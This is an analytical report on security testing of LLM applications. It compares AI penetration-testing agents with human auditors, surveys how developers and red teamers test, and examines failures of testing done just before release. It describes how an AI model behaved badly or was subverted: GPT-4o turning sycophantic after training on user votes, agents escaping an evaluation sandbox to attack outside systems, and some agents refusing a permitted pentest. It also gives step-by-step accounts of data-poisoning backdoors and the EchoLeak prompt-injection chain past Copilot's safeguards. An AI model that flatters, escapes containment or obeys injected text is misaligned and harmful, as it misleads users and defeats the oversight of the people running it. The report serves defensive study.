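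Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choices with those of experts, so the time saving they claim has no measured human baseline. They expect a complete assessment to take days.

The evidence is stronger for attacks on ordinary computer systems. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten security professionals and several AI agents attack a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional $2,000 for up to ten hours' work and scored every valid finding for seriousness and technical difficulty. They also built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other models and a separate component checks each finding before submitting it.

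A version of ARTEMIS that combined models from several companies beat nine of the ten professionals, and nine of its 11 reports were valid. A cheaper version that used only GPT-5 beat five of the professionals, but six of its 11 reports were valid. Existing agents did worse. Two refused the task, one stalled before finding anything, and the others mostly reported what a simple scan would show.

The lists of findings are more informative than the ranking. Together the professionals found 49 distinct flaws, but none of them found more than 13, so even a good tester working alone found only about a quarter of the total, at least in ten hours on a network this large. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each on only one or two people's lists. If the shop hired a second pair of auditors, they would probably find a noticeably different set of flaws.

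ARTEMIS and the professionals also missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote administration web page. ARTEMIS couldn't operate the page's graphical controls, so it looked up known faults in the product, reported some minor ones and moved on. The professionals gave up on an old server because their browsers blocked its outdated encrypted connection. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached that server from the command line and broke in.

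The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was noticing a weakness rather than exploiting it. One flaw was in a mail server that let anyone send properly signed email in another person's name. ARTEMIS found it when given even a slight hint about the flaw, but not when told only which machine to examine. Finding the shop's forged-email problem similarly depends on somebody thinking to question the sender's address.

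The cheaper version cost about $18 an hour to run and the better one $59, compared with roughly $60 an hour for a professional in the United States. These figures don't include the time people spend sorting false reports from real ones. They also don't include the work of the researcher who watched every session, ready to stop it, or of the university employee who monitored the network.

The same researchers designed the agent, the scoring and the comparison, and they had too few participants for a statistical test. Ten hours is short for work that usually takes one or two weeks, and more time might help people more than it would help an agent that tends to report a flaw and move on. The university's staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. But the agents ran on models from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

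More recent work points that way, at least for software flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint partly from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reviewed more than 50,000 sources with the help of AI agents. It concludes that by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help. Within months, models anyone can download reached a similar level at finding and confirming them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly always without human intervention. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes using one agent workflow on targets as different as operating systems, firmware and web applications.

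Lbath and colleagues measure how many of an agent's reports are correct, because nobody knows how many flaws the agent misses in real software. Their review therefore shows that agents can do expert work, but not that they find everything an expert would. It also excludes network configuration and what an attacker does after proving a flaw exists, both of which can matter in an audit.

Competitions give some idea of what agents can't yet do, though, like Crucible, they only include targets that have a solution. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports that an agent called PentestGPT v2 entered a live hacking competition in 2025 and broke into ten of 13 new machines, which put it in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It broke into all eight easy and medium machines and failed on both of the hardest. The paper takes this as a sign that the agent is ready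 for typical company systems, which seems premature, because the organisers build competition machines to be broken into. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, similarly object in *From Controlled to the Wild* that tests with a predefined goal give little guidance on which agent will do best against real targets.

Agents don't make older tools redundant either. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares language models with a code scanner that Snyk sells, which looks for known patterns of error. Claude Opus 4.6 found every listed flaw of some types and none of others, such as certain missing limits on resource use. Snyk used the scanner's results as the answer key, so the scanner's perfect score is meaningless, and a real flaw that only the model found would not have counted. Still, the model's uneven results suggest that the shop should run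 both a model and a scanner on the code around its assistant.

Handing an audit to an agent also creates a risk that a written agreement doesn't cover. Lbath and colleagues mention that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI used an unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. No agent left the permitted area in the university study. But the shop has forbidden its auditors to touch the payment company's servers. If it used an agent, it would have to enforce that rule by blocking the connection.

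An agent could already do much of the auditors' work of finding flaws in the shop's ordinary code and outdated components, with a person checking its reports. There is much less evidence that it could do the same for flaws that arise from how the model and the software around it interact. None of these studies compared an agent and a security team on the same LLM application.

### Weaknesses by practice

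The table compares the two practices for seven kinds of weakness. "Measured" means a study counted successes, "case" means a documented example exists, and "reasoned" means the entry follows from how the practice works. AI agents have no separate column because either developers or a security team could run them.

| Weakness | Developers' automated testing | Security audit |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | Tends to find them, because software can replay and vary thousands. Measured: Mulla and colleagues, though persistence explains part of the result | Can find them, but each attempt takes expensive time. Reasoned |
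| Indirect injection | An adaptive search finds many, a stored attack few. Measured: Nasr and colleagues | Tends to find it, given enough people or time. Measured: Nasr and colleagues, in a competition rather than an audit |
| Broken permissions | Finds breaches of rules that the developers wrote down. Case: the NVISO consultant's test chatbot | Can also find access that nobody thought to forbid. Case: NVIDIA's findings on document retrieval |
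| Vulnerable components | Attack prompts miss them, but an ordinary scan for outdated software can find them. Reasoned | Tends to find them. Measured on a network, not an LLM application: Lin and colleagues |
| Chained flaws | Tends to miss them, because most tests look for one failure at a time. Reasoned | Finds some of them. Case: Microsoft's three-step theft of user data |
| Unfamiliar harms | Tends to miss whatever its instructions leave out. Measured in one small test of languages: Gaikwad | Depends on what the auditors know about the users. Reasoned |
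| Behavioural regressions | Tends to find them, because the same tests run after every change. Reasoned | Misses any that appear after the audit ends. Reasoned |

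## Who does the testing in practice, and how is the work divided?

Developers test LLM applications largely by hand, and few of the projects researchers have examined contain tests for prompt injection. Security specialists often join when the product is nearly finished, and some have faced pressure not to find too many problems. The evidence comes from interviews, surveys and public code, so it is limited for companies that keep their tests private.

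### How developers test

In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 reports by students in a third-year university course. The students, in 21 teams, had built working applications, such as meal planners and digital wardrobes, around a language model. They mostly explored by hand, trying different prompts with some goal in mind. Unplanned manual testing was the next most common approach. Fewer teams wrote test cases in advance or automated the testing of single components, and fewer still automated tests of how the components worked together.

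The five approaches in the study don't include attack testing. The students wanted to know whether the application worked, and often couldn't tell whether an odd response was wrong or just unexpected. Their course taught and graded software testing, so they may have tested more carefully than many beginners. But they had no training in testing prompts and no customers who could lose money. The paper gives no counts, so it supports only a rough ranking of methods.

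Experienced developers seem to work in much the same way, judging by five interviews in Lee and Kahng (2026), *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*. The interviewees, who built products such as banking chatbots and software that summarises calls to a call centre, usually judged a prompt change by intuition after looking at a handful of outputs. On one team, three developers held sessions of one to two hours, sent about 100 queries in total, and settled on the system prompt if the results looked good. Even if all 100 responses had been fine, the failure rate could still have been about 3%.

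Formal evaluation was rare because it took so much labour. One interviewee could get people to review the outputs only about once a month. The test sets were often lists in a shared document. The interviewees tested more carefully for harmful or embarrassing outputs, including ones a particular client had forbidden, such as mentions of a competitor's products. Some hired outside firms for these tests when they lacked the expertise.

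Five people are too few to show how common these habits are. Lee and Kahng also used the interviews to design a tool for more systematic testing, so they had a reason to look for unsystematic testing. Still, the habits they describe fit the evidence from a larger group.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. Its headline figure, based on 31 answers, is that 74% rely on people to check whether outputs are correct. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. This sample wasn't random, since the researchers found many respondents at their own events and through professional networks.

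The 74% also covers more than testing, because some of the people doing the checking are users who approve an agent's suggestion before acting on it. An engineer who reads a suggested repair before carrying it out may prevent an accident, but she isn't testing the next version of the agent. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also used a model as a grader, while 42% used fixed rules.

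Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no stored set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Of the other five, one wrote its test set from scratch and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

The interviewees also put quality ahead of security. They expected the system's design to provide most of the protection, for example by letting an agent read data but not change it. This is reasonable for an agent that drafts reports for a company's own engineers, and 52% of the surveyed agents mainly served employees. It would be a poor choice for the shop, whose assistant reads email from strangers and pays refunds.

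### What the code shows

People may describe their testing habits inaccurately, so it helps to compare their accounts with public code. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers the tests in 39 toolkits for building agents and 439 applications built with such toolkits. More than 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows, whose behaviour is predictable. Less than 5% went into the part where the model plans what to do, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. If the shop followed this pattern, it would have many tests for the refund tool and almost none whose results would change when a developer reworded the system prompt.

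The sample probably overstates how much developers test, because Hasan and colleagues excluded applications with fewer than two test files, which removed 705 of the 1,144 that met their other conditions. Some of the 705 may have had tests under unusual file names, but many probably had few or none.

However, counting tests may understate how much attention prompts receive. A single test function can send 200 emails to an assistant, while a refund tool may need a separate function for each of 50 simple cases. The count also misses evaluations that developers keep outside the code, such as the shared documents that Lee and Kahng heard about.

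In a newer study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for security tests in 157 popular open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026.

| What the project contains | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or attack exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
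| Tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

The categories overlap. The result in the last row looks worst for the projects that most need such tests, those where the researchers saw a route for outside text to influence a later action. Of these 45 projects, 97.8% had no matching attack test, which corresponds to 44 projects.

This is less negligent than it sounds, because developers can also protect an agent by testing the limits around the model. For example, browser-use, which lets an agent operate a web browser, has no matching attack tests, but its developers check that the code blocks forbidden websites and removes passwords from the text the agent reads. If that code works, it limits the damage from an injected instruction, however it is worded.

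A test of a limit on an agent covers only the routes that pass through that limit. Dai and colleagues found that projects often let an agent reach the same files or commands by several routes and did not always protect each one. An attack test that starts from a hostile web page and checks what the agent finally does could reveal an unprotected route that the developers had forgotten.

The researchers could see only public files, so they would have missed tests that companies run privately. They used language models to help find material and checked the results by hand, but did not measure how often reviewers agreed. Their counts show which kinds of tests a project has but don't measure how good those tests are.

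### What red teamers say about their work

*Organization Matters* describes the specialists' side, based on interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The interviewees included company employees, staff of outside testing firms, engineers who tested alongside other duties, and university researchers. The first two interviews were used to refine the questions, and some of the paper's counts cover only the other 15 people.

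Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean rebuilding the product and missing the launch date. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

Another tester's team got into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. The team had also produced fake disaster reports, which leaders at first thought might attract attention on social media. Later, leaders ordered the team to stop the attacks. According to the tester, the leaders were furious and wanted the defenders to win, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

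Many of the testers were so junior that they would struggle to persuade a director to delay a launch, even if they found a flaw in the product's design. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns.

The work could also be distressing, and most of the testers' companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman said that after men complained or left, managers gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography to female testers, whom they considered less likely to quit. A company that assigns testing to people who can't refuse it will also lose experienced testers.

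Eleven of the 15 testers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. They found the tools inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Much of the testers' work concerned harmful or politically sensitive content, which is hard to grade without understanding its meaning. Their complaints may apply less to the shop's refund tests, because code can check whether a payment occurred. Tools have also changed since these interviews, which the researchers published in 2025.

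Some testers used AI for part of their work. One had collected false news stories from the web to attack a model, but found few that were convincing. He asked ChatGPT to rewrite each story in many versions, and his team adopted the method. He said his side, rather than the defenders, then began to lead the exercises.

*Organization Matters* also argues that testers become less creative when they work closely with developers, because knowing how a system was built leads them to look for faults its builders already expect. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on the opinion of one university researcher. The opposite problem also came up when a manager told an outside expert to avoid all published attacks, assuming the engineers had already fixed them. Old attacks often still work, so a team that tries only new ones may miss an easy way in.

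A sample this small can show that these pressures exist and how they work, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited people through social networks and referrals, and heard mostly from testers rather than from the managers they criticised. A manager might have said that the team was attacking something outside the agreed scope. Still, a company can guard against such pressure without knowing whether it affects one team in ten or most of them, since deciding in advance who will receive the findings takes almost no effort.

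### Three ways to divide the work

A company can leave testing to its developers, set up a central team that serves many products, or hire an outside firm. None of these studies compares the three arrangements, so the table is based mostly on reasoning.

| | Developers alone | A central team | An outside firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the product | Detailed, but they may share the assumptions that caused a fault | Good knowledge of the company's systems, less of each product | Limited to what the client reveals and the testers discover, with experience from other clients |
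| Independence | Little, because they judge their own work | Some, though the testers share an employer with the developers | A separate employer, but the client pays and may or may not return |
| Cost | Developers' time, and little for each repeated test | Permanent salaries, spread over many products | A new fee for each engagement |
| Authority to block a release | They can set a release gate, and can also loosen it | Whatever the company's management grants | Usually none, beyond refusing to soften the report |

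Only the developers can realistically test every change, because a central team has too many products to look after. Even Microsoft's AI Red Team had carried out roughly one operation per product at most by October 2024. But a central team can recognise a fault it has seen elsewhere in the company and build tools that every product team can use.

A shop with one assistant doesn't need a central team, and an outside firm is the obvious source of specialist skills. At roughly $60 an hour, the rate used in Lin and colleagues' comparison, two auditors working full time for two weeks earn about $9,600, before the firm adds overheads and profit. That may be a reasonable price for examining a new refund tool, but it would be hard to justify for every rewording of the system prompt.

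The authority to block a release is easy to overlook. A specialist may discover that the assistant discloses addresses, but the person who decides whether to launch is often also responsible for meeting the launch date. Microsoft leaves repairs to the product team, which understands the code. But if a product team can also decide to leave a serious flaw unrepaired, it is judging its own work again.

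Testers with a veto will tend to block too many launches if they get blamed for every incident and get no credit for a successful launch. The shop could instead give the decision to whoever would bear the loss, such as the head of finance when the risk involves refunds, or the person responsible for customer data when it involves addresses. That person could still allow a launch with a known risk, but would have to accept the risk in writing.

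### Is an independent tester a better one?

The argument for independent testing is that developers who test their own application choose the attacks, the grader and the pass threshold, and can make all three too easy without meaning to. The shop's developers missed the forged email that exposed Anna's address because they built both the assistant and its tests assuming that senders were genuine.

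Testers who work closely with the product also have advantages. A developer may remember a rushed change to the refund tool that an outsider would need days to discover. She is also still there after the audit, so she can retest a fix when someone changes it six months later. An outsider who knows little about the product may be impartial but report mostly trivial faults.

Hiring outsiders doesn't remove the pressure either. In *Organization Matters*, the tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win and the tester whose leaders stopped the weather attacks both worked for outside firms. A firm that depends on repeat business has reason to keep its client happy, just as an employee has reason to please a manager. These two cases don't show that outsiders face more pressure than employees.

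The contract can protect auditors from some of the pressure that the interviewees described. The shop can agree to pay the full fee whatever the auditors find, and to have the report go to the owner and the product manager at the same time. It can also let the developers answer a finding but not delete it. Similar rules would help a testing team inside the company.

The same question arises for tools. In 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, the company behind the open-source testing tool. A model supplier would then own a tool that customers use to decide whether its own and its competitors' models are safe enough. It would have an incentive to neglect attacks that expose weaknesses in its own models, or to write grading rules that favor them. Competitors might also hesitate to contribute new attacks to a tool that a rival controls.

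However, an incentive isn't evidence of bias, and such an owner also has advantages. A large model supplier can pay people to keep the attacks up to date. It also sees how people misuse its models and could use that experience to write tests for its customers. It benefits when those customers' products don't fail in public.

Open code offers some protection, because outsiders can read the attacks and grading rules and notice if they change. If an owner stopped publishing the code, users could keep using the last open version, but someone would have to maintain it, and a collection of attacks goes out of date quickly.

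For the shop, the conflict of interest would matter most when choosing between OpenAI's model and a competitor's. It matters much less for the refund tool, because OpenAI didn't write that tool and the shop's own code determines whether a payment broke the rules. Before choosing a supplier, the shop could run a second, unrelated testing tool and have people label a sample of responses from each model. Bias in the first tool's grader would probably show up in at least one of these checks.

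### From an auditor's finding to a regression test

A finding protects the shop only if someone repairs the fault and keeps a test for it. Lee and Kahng claim, citing earlier work, that red teams' findings rarely reach a lasting test set. They do not measure how often this happens, but following the forged email through the shop shows how easily a finding can get lost.

The auditor is responsible for the first step, describing the attack so that someone else can repeat it. If the auditor reports only that the assistant disclosed an address, the developers will probably look for a fault in the system prompt. The report has to mention the false sender, the separate reply address and the warning that the assistant's software ignored. Faults in a model's behaviour are harder to pass on. A student in the study by Magalhaes and colleagues complained that other people couldn't easily re-create faulty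 responses, so for these the auditor should also hand over the model's full input.

The next step is to assign the repair, which may not have an owner. An administrator runs the mail server, one developer wrote the email handling and another wrote the order lookup. Each could reasonably think the fault is someone else's responsibility. The manager who commissioned the audit should therefore add every finding to the developers' usual bug list and assign it to a named person with a deadline, because nobody will fix a finding that stays in the manager's inbox.

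The developer assigned the bug tries to repeat the attack but fails, because the testing tool's connector can't forge a sender. If she is in a hurry, she may close the bug as impossible to reproduce. To reproduce the attack, she first has to extend the connector so that a test can set the sender and the reply address separately. Nobody planned for this work, so the manager has to make time for it.

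The administrator then changes the mail server to reject emails that fail the sender check, and the developer changes the assistant's software to send order details only to the address on the order. Either change alone stops the auditor's attack. Having both improves security but makes testing harder, because one protection could later break unnoticed while the other still works.

Dai and colleagues recommend tests that fail when someone removes the protection. The developer, who owns the regression tests, therefore needs two such tests, both run on a copy of the system. In one, she switches off the sender check and confirms that the reply still goes to Anna. In the other, she switches off the rule about replies and confirms that the server rejects the email. She also runs the original attack against the old version. If the test doesn't fail there, it doesn't detect the fault that the auditor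 found.

If the shop's developer saves only the auditor's exact email as a test, she may miss a slightly different email that still works. Lee and Kahng's tool addresses this problem for faulty responses. When a user marks a response as wrong, the tool asks for the reason, generates three similar inputs to check whether the reason applies more widely, and adds the labelled cases to a growing test set. In a study, 16 participants built larger test sets with this tool than with a simpler one. Their tasks were about moderating a student forum and restaurant reviews, so the result may not carry over to permissions. The developer could still apply the idea there by adding a forged email from a member of staff, a request to copy the reply to a second address, and a forged message within an existing thread.

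The auditor is responsible for retesting a repair if the contract covers the cost. Otherwise, the developer who made the repair is the only person who has tried to get around it.

After that, whether the finding stays tested depends on whoever maintains the test suite. A colleague may delete a slow test whose purpose nobody wrote down. Or the shop may add a chat window where customers can ask about their orders. The email tests don't cover the chat, so they will keep passing even if it reveals Anna's address to anyone who types her name. Dai and colleagues advise developers to define protections by what they protect rather than by interface. For the shop, this means running the test for Anna's address through every channel that can reach her order, and making the developer who adds a channel responsible for adding it to the test.

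## What does testing at the end of development miss?

End-stage testing, shortly before release, misses flaws that don't exist yet, flaws that the test environment hides, and planted flaws that stay dormant until a trigger appears. It can also miss flaws that arise from a combination of parts, although it has a better chance of finding these than earlier tests of single parts. Sometimes it finds a flaw that the company can no longer afford to repair. (Failures that are merely rare can escape at any stage, because few tests include enough runs to reveal them.)

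### Changes after sign-off

Suppose the shop's auditors finish on 1 March and the shop releases its assistant a week later. In April the shop starts a loyalty scheme, and a developer gives the assistant a tool that turns points into store credit. The €100 limit is in the refund tool's code, so it doesn't apply to the new tool. The auditors could not have found this flaw, because the shop had no loyalty scheme in March.

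Changes can also come from people who don't think of themselves as changing software. A marketing employee might edit a help article to promise that the shop will always find a solution for unhappy customers, and the assistant may then offer refunds that the policy rules out.

The model's supplier can change the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of the model's launch there in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, the later part of training that shapes how a model responds. A version therefore lasted about ten weeks on average, after which any test of it was out of date.

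Between April 24 and 29, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o, then changed its instructions, and then restored the previous version. OpenAI had expected the new version's changes to be subtle, so it didn't announce them proactively, and its release notes explained little. Anyone who relied on an earlier test of ChatGPT had no obvious reason to repeat it.

An application can also get worse when nobody changes it. Majumdar and colleagues point out that performance usually declines as the world moves away from the conditions a system was trained for. If a courier goes on strike, for example, the shop will receive thousands of emails about late parcels, while its tests cover mostly broken ones. Majumdar and colleagues also say that companies often fail to test changes to a live system thoroughly. They give no figures for either claim, but both fit the way the shop works,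 since it budgets and schedules audits but not edits to help articles.

### What the test environment hides

The shop's auditors worked on a copy of the assistant that held a few invented customers. The real system holds thousands, some of whom share a name or an address or have email threads that go back years. The order lookup in the copy always responded at once. On a busy day, such as the last Friday in November, the real lookup might slow down so much that it returns an empty result, and the assistant would tell customers that their orders don't exist.

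Testers can simulate a busy day by sending more emails, but it is harder to simulate how a person is affected by many conversations. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented example of a release that went wrong in this way. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had checked the new version in several ways:

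- It ran stored evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- It ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some worried about a change in tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.
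- It gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. They seemed to like it.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process. The company relied on its good test results despite a few testers' unease.

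The A/B test involved real users, but it missed the problem because it recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. People often enjoy being agreed with, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the advice did them any good a month later. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

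OpenAI had also used the same kind of feedback to train the new version, by adding a reward based on users' votes. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An A/B test that counts votes is a poor check on a model trained to win them, because the model is likely to do well whether or not it has improved in any other way.

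Testers may also have missed part of the problem if they used new accounts. ChatGPT can store information about a user from earlier conversations, and OpenAI saw cases where this made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

However, the flaw appeared quickly. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. A set of test conversations in which the user is angry or mistaken might have revealed the flaw before release, and human testers nearly identified it without one. The failure therefore had as much to do with what OpenAI measured, and which evidence it trusted, as with when it tested. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. Its account is candid, but it contains no scores and came out a week after the release, so outsiders can't check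 how clear the warning signs were.

Similarly, if the shop adjusts the assistant to raise customer satisfaction, the assistant may start granting doubtful refunds. An A/B test would show happier customers, but the shop would notice the loss only when someone compared the quarter's refunds with the previous quarter's.

### Flaws that wait for a trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The attacker can plant it by poisoning the training data with documents that teach the behaviour. More testing helps find a failure that occurs at random in 1% of runs, but it does little to find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. If the attacker chose one of a million equally likely phrases and testers try 10,000 of them, they have a 1% chance of finding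 the trigger.

Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that attackers may need to poison far less training data than previously assumed (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poisoned text, which few attackers could place.

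The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted each model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during training by checking how unpredictable the text became.

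The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Larger models need more training text, much of it from the public web, so attackers get more places to plant documents without having to write many more of them.

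A further experiment tested a trigger that would be more of a security problem for the shop than gibberish. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished model from Meta, which means they gave it extra training for a particular purpose. Their examples taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard tests of ability as a model fine-tuned without poison. Neither a safety evaluation without the trigger nor a capability test would have raised suspicion.

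These results don't show that anyone can plant a working backdoor in a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives suppliers' later safety training, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Commercial models may also be much larger than 13 billion parameters, and a complicated behaviour, such as requesting refunds for a particular customer, might take more than 250 documents to teach.

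Neither the shop nor its auditors can inspect the supplier's training data, so the shop can only limit what a backdoor could do, for example through the checks in the refund tool's code.

If the shop fine-tunes a model on its old emails, it takes on some of the supplier's risk of poisoned training data, because customers wrote half of that material. Each poisoned example in the Llama experiment paired a request with a harmful answer, whereas an outsider who writes to the shop controls only the request. But if the assistant has already been tricked into giving some bad answers, and nobody removes them, the training data will contain both the requests and the bad answers.

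Planting text in the data that an application retrieves is much easier, because the attacker doesn't have to influence training. An ordinary question triggers the attack by leading the search component to the planted document. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, used this method in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. The attacker's email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the email covered many common office topics so that more questions would retrieve it.

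A test mailbox contains no such email unless testers put one there. They can do this with a tool such as PyRIT, so planted documents are easier to test for than backdoors in a model.

### Safeguards that fail together

EchoLeak also shows how an attack can get past several safeguards by using a gap in each. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. The following table is based on Ravia's account and on *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study that draws on published material.

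| Component | Its purpose | Why it didn't stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | To block text with instructions for the assistant | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
| Search | To find material relevant to the employee's question | It placed an outsider's email alongside internal documents |
| Model | To answer the question | It followed the email and put private data into a web address in its answer |
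| Link filter | To remove links to outside websites | It missed one of the notations for writing a link |
| Chat window | To display the answer | It loaded images automatically, which sent the address without a click |
| List of approved websites | To block images from unknown servers | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch content from other servers on request |

Most of these components would probably have passed a simple test individually. The filter removed links in the usual notation, and the list of approved websites blocked an image from the attacker's server. The Teams service fetched content, as it normally does. The danger arose because a model that could be manipulated by an email was able to reach that service through the chat window.

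The attack also took persistence. Aim Labs' first version worked only if the employee clicked a link. The researchers then tried an image, but the list of approved websites blocked it. They found a way around the list through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it required the employee to accept an invitation from a stranger. They found the Teams service only after these attempts. A tester who had stopped at the blocked image would have correctly reported that the safeguard worked.

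Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft repaired the flaw in May and published an advisory in June. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to make this one sound very important, but Microsoft confirmed and repaired the flaw, which leaves little doubt that the attack worked. Neither account gives a success rate.

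EchoLeak shows that the flaw was present in a product that companies were using. It does not show which test failed to find the flaw, because Microsoft has not published its pre-release tests of Copilot. Perhaps nobody tried this combination, or a tester found part of it and rated it as minor. A later change to the link filter or the Teams service may also have introduced the flaw.

EchoLeak relied on components particular to Microsoft, but it followed a known pattern. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which hostile text gets a model to put private data into a link. A pre-release team could have started from that pattern and looked for any way Copilot's answers might reach an outside server.

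End-stage testing has an advantage over earlier tests here. While developers are still building the link filter, they can't test it with a chat window and a list of approved websites that don't exist yet. Once they have assembled the product, a tester can send it an email and watch what comes out, without knowing in advance which component will fail. The shop's auditors could find the forged-email flaw this way.

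Even so, nobody can try every combination in two weeks. An application with ten components has 45 pairs of components and 210 groups of four. Testers have to choose which combinations to try, and a list of the routes by which data can enter and leave the application is a better guide than a list of components.

Testing the assembled product can also miss problems that no evaluation measures. OpenAI tested each change to GPT-4o separately and then evaluated the combined version. It initially thought that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have produced sycophancy together. The combined version still passed because the release process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

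### Flaws that come with the design

Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An attacker who controls the text can try to get the model to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three would prevent this kind of theft, but the product may need all of them. Copilot, for example, is useful largely because it can combine an employee's emails with internal files.

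Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. They concede that this rule would sometimes make Copilot ignore relevant information. For example, a salesperson who asks what a customer has agreed to needs both the customer's email and the internal contract. They ran no experiments to test this, but their conclusion follows fairly directly from how the attack worked.

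According to their account, Microsoft now removes certain links and images from outside content, and has reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Removing links blocks one route of attack and barely changes the product. Keeping outside messages away addresses the underlying problem, but customers lose some of the product's functionality. Ravia maintains that EchoLeak results from general design flaws that other applications with retrieval share. If so, attackers can look for another route when one is blocked.

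Majumdar and colleagues trace such failures to decisions made long before anyone writes code. They want teams to ask at the start whether the problem needs AI at all, and to design monitoring and controls into the product instead of adding them once it is finished. They don't count how many failures began with an early decision, but EchoLeak supports their argument in one respect, because putting outsiders' emails and internal files into the same text was a design decision.

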